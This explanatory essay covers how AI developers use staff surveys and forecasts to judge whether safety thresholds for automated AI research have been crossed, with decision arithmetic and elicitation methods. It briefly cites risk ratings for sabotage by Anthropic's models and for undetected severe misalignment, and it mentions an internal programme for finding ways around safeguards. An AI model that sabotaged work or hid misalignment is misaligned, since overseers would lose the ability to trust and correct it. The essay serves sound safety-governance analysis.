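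Daily use involves far more people and hours than a survey, and it tests the model on the work in question. But nobody outside Anthropic can check how the officer weighed one impression against another, or whether he heard from the employee who thought the model already qualified. METR would find months of conversations much harder to criticise than the wording of a questionnaire.

### Staff judgement behind the measurements

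With Mythos Preview, Anthropic also introduced a measure of how quickly its models were improving. It combined results from hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, into a single score for each model and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The reasoning was similar to that behind the old task tests. If progress had not accelerated, AI could not be accelerating it, so the measure could rule out the danger.

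Anthropic estimated that progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the later one. The estimates were very uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely.

Anthropic therefore had to explain the acceleration, so it went back to its staff and interviewed those responsible for the advances it could identify. They confirmed that they had made these advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least support publicly, because the details were commercially or scientifically sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more information. It also pointed out that the measure reflects how its earlier models contributed to Mythos Preview and can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors.

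A poll of staff was part of the same argument, and the geometric mean of their uplift estimates was about 4x. Under the rule for Opus 4.5, a survey could help rule out AI R&D-4 only if the median was below 3x. This poll would probably have failed that test, though it reported a geometric mean rather than a median, and Anthropic had replaced the threshold by then.

In the first weeks of internal use, some employees claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that focusing on positive claims introduced some selection bias. The same bias affected the follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey.

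The overall conclusion was that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, and Anthropic held it with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### The August report and the automation index

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was significantly speeding up its internal research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of that work. Claude was also writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the best task-based tests were still saturated and that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before.

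The commentary describes that rating as unchanged, but the rating in the February report's summary was "very low". If both ratings are reported accurately, Anthropic's assessment of the risk rose between the two reports.

The August report apparently lacked the kind of outside check that METR had given the first. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review but had not done so, and he thought it should next time. He also noted that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication, which he considered a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

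In September, Anthropic began publishing the R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. By Anthropic's figures, the share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index doesn't require staff to forecast anything.

The February figure fits the majority view in the Opus 4.6 survey. If the model could already replace junior researchers, as two of the 16 first said, one might expect it to have led more than 1% of the work. But the index measures what the company has chosen to hand over, so a cautious company could have a capable model and a low score. The index also depends on judgement, because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. An outsider would want to know how often experienced researchers agree with the ratings before trusting them.

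The index would also be better for staff forecasts than the question about replacing researchers. Anthropic could ask employees for the probability that the share will exceed 40% in three months, and separately in six months, then score their answers when the figures come out.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published comparable surveys of staff about whether a model has crossed a threshold, so outsiders can't examine their employees' opinions as METR examined those of Anthropic's employees. Their decisions may depend just as much on such opinions, since someone at any developer has to interpret the test results.

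## How forecasts can inform safety framework decisions

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what its current models could do. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, quotes the statement from the company's amended prospectus. A system card from the day before says that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses a single model, while the prospectus describes how fast models are improving.

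Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when, so outsiders can't check the forecast. But Anthropic has now used a forecast to decide whether a threshold counts as met. Developers can also use forecasts to estimate how long they have to prepare safeguards, choose which tests to run, and supply numbers for a risk model. These four uses require different questions, so a survey designed for one may be useless for another.

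### Has the threshold been crossed?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explicitly allows a decision like the one in November. One way to meet the threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic may "observe or expect". Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues. If computing power and better methods are together worth a ninefold increase in scale in a normal year, a year at double the pace is worth an 81-fold increase.

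The policy gives no probabilities for "expect", "plausible" or "likely". Suppose an engineer gives a 60% chance that progress will double, a 70% chance that automation would be largely responsible if it did, and an 80% chance of further acceleration if both happen. Each answer is above 50%, but the chance that all three conditions hold is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 34%. A developer that required each answer to be above 50% would count the threshold as met, while one that required the combined chance to be above 50% would not.

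Anthropic's estimates have also been very close to the threshold. In its August Risk Report, the company said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR has since reviewed the unredacted version of that part of the report and, according to Zinner, calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Unless that estimate is extremely precise, the true figure is almost as likely to be above 2 as below it. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

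OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities that could create new risks of severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains its two thresholds: "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, based on test results and expert assessments.

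"Cannot rule out" is a much lower bar than "has crossed". Someone who gives a model a 15% chance of having a dangerous ability can't rule it out, but wouldn't conclude that the model has it. The same staff forecasts could therefore trigger safeguards under the first wording but not the second.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests. The company sets alert thresholds low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. Choosing a threshold requires forecasting how much models can improve between tests, even if nobody writes the forecast down.

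### When a precaution is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding how sure one needs to be. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if a dangerous event happens, and the event has probability *p*. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the developer pays *C* whatever happens. The precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

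For example, if delaying a release costs $50 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, the cut-off is a 5% chance of that loss. An engineer who puts the chance at 1% expects a loss of $10 million without the delay and should oppose it, while one who puts it at 45% expects a loss of $450 million and should support it. Both would choose "under 50%", the lowest answer in Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, so even if all 16 respondents chose it, their answers wouldn't show whether to delay. Adding an "under 1%" option, as METR suggested, would help only if most people chose it, because a forecast between 1% and 50% could still be on either side of the cut-off.

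Few precautions prevent the whole loss. If one prevents only a share *s* of it, the cut-off rises to *C* / (*s* × *L*). Here are some invented figures for the same $1 billion loss:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of the evidence | $2 million | 20% | 1% |
| Closer monitoring of the model | $12 million | 40% | 3% |
| Delay to strengthen safeguards | $50 million | 50% | 10% |

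A forecast of 4% would justify the first two precautions but not the third. Taking one precaution can also raise the forecast needed to justify another. Once monitoring has cut the possible loss to $600 million, a delay that halves the remaining loss prevents only $300 million, so the forecast needed to justify the delay rises to 17%. A developer with several options therefore needs forecasts that distinguish between small probabilities, which is the best reason to let staff give any percentage.

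The cut-off also depends on whose losses count. If a company would bear only a tenth of the $1 billion loss and considered only its own interests, it would not pay $50 million to prevent the whole loss until the probability reached 50%. Anthropic's policy aims for benefits to exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large", which would count the full loss.

Competition is a stronger reason to raise the cut-off. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. If there is a 70% chance that a competitor's model would cause the same loss anyway, a delay prevents only 30% of the expected loss, and the cut-off rises from 5% to 17%. The arithmetic is correct, but every developer can make the same argument about its competitors, and if they all act on it, none will delay.

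Anthropic's partial answer is to commit to delaying as needed if it has built, or will imminently build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Applying the commitment requires one forecast about Anthropic's models and another about its competitors' models, and Anthropic's staff have private information only about their own.

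Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, which he called substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can change the risk of disaster by what they do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. A useful survey would therefore ask how the risk depends on developers' actions. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional questions because a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether any particular action would change the risk. A developer considering a delay should ask for the probability of harm with the delay and without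 it. The difference is an estimate of how much the delay would reduce the risk.

### Contradictions that change the decision

Suppose the cut-off is 5%, and an engineer gives a 20% chance that a new model crosses a threshold and, if it does, a 15% chance that it causes a serious accident under the current safeguards. These answers imply a 3% chance of both, but when the survey asks her for that chance directly, she says 12%. Whether the developer should go ahead or delay then depends on which figure it uses.

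Adjusting the engineer's three answers to make them coherent can't settle the decision. The adjustment that comes with the arbitrage measure puts the chance of both events at about 6.1%, just above the cut-off. The adjustment with the smallest total squared change puts it at about 3.6%, just below the cut-off. The decision would depend on which method the analyst chose, and the engineer gave neither figure.

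Someone has to ask her what she meant, because her answers could have several explanations. She might have answered the conditional question carelessly and actually believe 60%, which would make 12% correct. She might have overestimated the combined event because the question described it vividly, as in the conjunction fallacy, and 3% would then be closer to her considered view. Or she might have read the last question as asking about any serious accident, including one caused by a model below the threshold. Her answers would then be coherent if she gives an accident an 11.25% chance when the model doesn't cross the threshold, since 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 11.25% = 12%. In that case, three-quarters of the risk would come from models below the threshold, and safeguards that start only at the threshold would miss it.

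If the developer has to decide before anyone can reach her, it can compare the two possible mistakes. With the earlier figures, delaying when the probability is 3% wastes an average of $20 million (the $50 million cost of delay minus an expected loss of $30 million). If the probability is 12%, failing to delay wastes an average of $70 million, because the expected loss is $120 million. If both readings are equally likely, the average probability is 7.5% and the expected loss is $75 million, which is more than the cost of delay, so the developer should delay.

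### How much time is left

Safeguards can take months to build. If one takes nine months, the developer needs to know the probability that a model crosses the threshold within nine months, because that is the chance of being caught unprepared even if work starts today. A median date doesn't give this probability. Here are two engineers who both give a median of two years:

| | Crossing within 9 months | Within 15 months | Median |
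|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer: the same chance every month | 23% | 35% | 24 months |
| Second engineer: 95% sure it will take 9 to 64 months | 2.5% | 17% | 24 months |

If the first engineer is right, starting today isn't enough. The developer also needs a stopgap, such as restricting who can use the model until the safeguards are ready.

Waiting is risky even on the second engineer's forecast of 2.5%. If the developer puts off the decision for six months, the safeguards won't be ready for 15 months, and her chance of the developer being caught unprepared rises to 17%. Starting today lowers the risk by about 15 percentage points on her forecast and 12 on the first engineer's, so she has slightly more reason to start now, even though her forecast for the next nine months is far lower. A survey should ask about both nine and 15 months, which also lets the analyst check whether the two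 answers are consistent.

Anthropic's first safety policy required a fixed buffer so that tests would give warning before a model with six times as much effective computing power reached a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It replaced the buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities, and noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

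Anthropic's current policy requires a public roadmap of safety goals. One goal, set in February 2026, was to develop an internal method of finding ways around the company's safeguards that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would achieve this by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved the goal on 6 October, after about seven and a half months instead of ten and a half.

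Another research project could just as easily finish late, so developers need forecasts for their safeguards as well as their models. Suppose the safeguards are equally likely to take six months or twelve, instead of taking exactly nine. The second engineer's chance of being caught unprepared then rises from 2.5% to 4.3%, because a slow project raises that chance more than a fast one lowers it.

Delays in noticing that a threshold has been crossed also use up time. In the prospectus, Anthropic described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators" and acknowledged that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. If noticing a crossing takes three months, a safeguard that takes nine months to prepare needs a forecast twelve months ahead. Waiting for proof would add further delay, which is a good argument for taking expected progress into account.

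Developers can also agree in advance on triggers for reassessing their plans, so that they rely less on long-range forecasts. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or when they substantially automate more than half of AI research. If a safeguard takes nine months to put in place, a trigger is useful only if it is likely to come at least nine months before the danger. Staff could also forecast the time between the trigger and the danger.

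OpenAI once gave forecasting a formal role. In the 2023 beta version of its framework, OpenAI asked its Preparedness team to forecast risks and report regularly to an internal advisory group, so the company could plan ahead.

### Which tests are worth running

A test is worth paying for if its result could change what the developer does. Suppose staff currently give a 3% chance of the $1 billion loss, so the developer wouldn't pay $50 million to prevent it. They think a new test has a 22% chance of a worrying result, which would raise their forecast to 10%. Any other result would lower it to 1%.

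Without the test, the expected loss is $30 million. With it, the developer would delay only after a worrying result, so the expected cost is

0.22 × $50 million + 0.78 × $10 million ≈ $19 million.

The test is therefore worth up to about $11 million. A test that would move the forecast to either 4% or 2% would be worth nothing for this decision, because the developer would go ahead in both cases. A test that would move a forecast of 50% to either 40% or 60% would also be worth nothing, because the developer would delay either way. However, the test on the 50% forecast would remove much more uncertainty, as measured by the Brier score, than the $11 million test.

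Staff can supply these numbers before anyone builds the test. Each person gives the probability of a worrying result and the probability of harm after each possible result. As with conditional trees, the average of the two later forecasts, weighted by the probability of each result, must equal the person's current forecast of harm, so the answers are easy to check for consistency.

None of the three companies' frameworks appears to require forecasts for this purpose, though Google DeepMind commissioned professional forecasters for *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) to predict when models would reach certain scores on its tests. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate tests changed so often. This gives its staff more freedom to choose informative tests, but also to choose reassuring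 ones.

### Supplying numbers to a risk model

A risk model breaks a disaster into steps and estimates the probability or size of each. Anthropic described its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the summary of the first one rates risks in words. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and rated novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

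The August report is more like a risk model because it divides its argument about misaligned models into separate claims. Anthropic calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1% and 70% would calculate a 0.3% chance that the misalignment exists and the mitigations fail (1% × 30%). A reader who takes them to mean 10% and 55% would calculate 4.5%, which is fifteen times as high. Many precautions would be justified at 4.5% but not at 0.3%.

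SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to quantify such steps. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which experts used results from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges for AI, to estimate probabilities in a scenario where someone misuses a model. The pilot tested whether experts could derive such estimates from benchmark results at all, and the team found the approach promising but in need of improvement.

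SaferAI then built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They cover the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A simplified version multiplies these four numbers to get the expected damage per year. If 100 groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI increases the four numbers by 30%, 40%, 50% and 10%, the damage triples, because 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.5 × 1.1 is about 3. Errors also multiply, so if the experts overestimate every number by 20%, the total will be about twice as high as it should be.

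The team got its estimates from a *Delphi* study and from language models playing the part of experts. RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior. Each expert answers privately. A facilitator then shows everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually with reasons, and the experts answer again. After one or more rounds, the facilitator combines the final answers. SaferAI fed the estimates into a simulation that repeatedly draws a value for each step from its range of uncertainty, which produces a range of possible damage totals instead of a single one.

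A related method called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds an open discussion between two rounds of private estimates. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) explains that the discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up misunderstandings, and the group doesn't have to agree. For a quantity such as the time needed to build a safeguard, each person gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the range contains the true value.

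The analyst then converts everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an engineer's best estimate is six months, and she is 60% confident that the answer is between four and ten months. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives three to twelve months. This assumes that the range grows in proportion to confidence, which is rarely exactly true, but comparing one person's 60% range with another's 90% range would be worse.

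For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute put conditional questions to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts' median forecast was a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. That forecast fell to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

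These answers can be used almost directly in the cost and loss rule. If we treat the medians as one person's forecasts, the safeguards reduce the annual risk by 1.1 percentage points, which would save at least 1,100 lives a year on average. Experts expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but testing in 2025 found that OpenAI's o3 model already had. A developer could still use the experts' forecast of the risk once AI reached that level.

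### A procedure for surveying technical staff

Developers could combine the better parts of these methods in a staff survey that takes a few days. Some of these steps have been tried in other settings, but apparently nobody has tested the whole procedure with AI developers' staff.

| Step | What the organiser does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Define the event | Writes down what counts, by what date and who will decide, then tries the wording on a few people | Strong evidence that wording changes AI researchers' answers |
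| Collect private answers | Lets people give any percentage, before any discussion | Simple arithmetic, and the known problems with copying |
| Include linked questions | Asks direct, conditional, earlier and later versions, spread through the survey | Experiments with students and language models |
| Record reasons and access | Asks for a sentence of reasoning and which test results each person has seen | Indirect evidence from language models |
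| Return contradictions | Sends everyone their answers and what those answers imply | Proposal |
| Discuss, then ask again | Collects second answers privately and keeps the first ones | Trials of Delphi and IDEA in other fields |
| Aggregate | Reports the average, the median and every individual answer, without names | Good evidence for averaging, less for any particular weights |
| Get an outside review | Gives a reviewer the full data and a free choice of whom to interview | METR's review of one Anthropic survey |

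The message about contradictions has to be neutral and go to everyone, unlike Anthropic's follow-up on Claude Opus 4.6. The engineer in the earlier example might receive this message: "Your first two answers imply 3% for the third question, where you gave 12%. Please change any answer you like, or explain how the questions differ." Colleagues whose answers were consistent would get a similar message and the same chance to change them.

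Staff know which answers would be expensive for their employer. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and its own employees can hardly meet that standard. An outside organisation could collect the forecasts and withhold the names from managers, who would still see the reasons and test results behind each forecast, though colleagues in a small team may guess who gave it. Anthropic also promises in its policy to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and to let staff report suspected breaches anonymously, so respondents could object if a report misrepresented their answers.

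Forecasters have a stronger incentive to distort their answers if a forecast automatically triggers an expensive precaution. Suppose 20 engineers know that their employer will delay a release if their average forecast is above 5%, and the average of what they actually believe is 6%. If one of them believes 30% but says 5%, the average falls to 4.75% and the release goes ahead. Someone who wants a delay can move the average even more, since a single answer of 100% brings it to 5% even if everyone else says zero.

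Scoring rules can't do much to deter misreporting. An engineer who believes an event has a 10% probability but reports 4% worsens her expected Brier score by (0.10 − 0.04)², or 0.0036. If her bonus fell by $10,000 for each point added to her Brier score, she would expect to lose $36 by misreporting.

A median would be harder to manipulate than an average, but it would ignore a well-informed minority. If nine people say 0.3% and one says 10%, the median is 0.3% and the average is about 1.3%. The decision rule needs the average, because expected loss rises in proportion to probability. A more practical safeguard is to let a high average trigger an inexpensive step first, such as an outside review. The reviewer could look for private information behind the highest and lowest answers before the developer decides on a delay. Outsiders could also answer the same questions, although they would lack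 some of the evidence.

Numbers can make guesses look like measurements, especially if a report gives an average of 6.3% without the individual answers. But the decision often needs little precision. If the cut-off is 5% and everyone's forecast is between 8% and 30%, the decision is the same whoever is right. If the forecasts range from 1% to 30%, the decision depends on who is right, and a verbal rating such as "low" would hide the disagreement. The developer should also consider a range of values for *C* and *L*, because they are guesses too. If the cut-off could reasonably be anywhere from 2% to 15%, a forecast of 6% can't settle the decision, and better estimates of the costs may be more useful than another survey.

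Developers find outside review the hardest step, because the evidence is often commercially sensitive. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, considers the company's Risk Reports and roadmaps valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. METR went further in its study of Anthropic in the autumn. It received scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of progress, and it interviewed researchers, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic then redacted much of the published version. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help competitors speed up too.

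The redacted material included forecasts of how future models would score. The November decision relied on this kind of evidence, so a reviewer would need to see the forecasts even if the public can't. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. But the company says it met the threshold because of models it expects to build, and that its newest released model hasn't crossed it. So it isn't clear whether the requirement applies yet, and Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.
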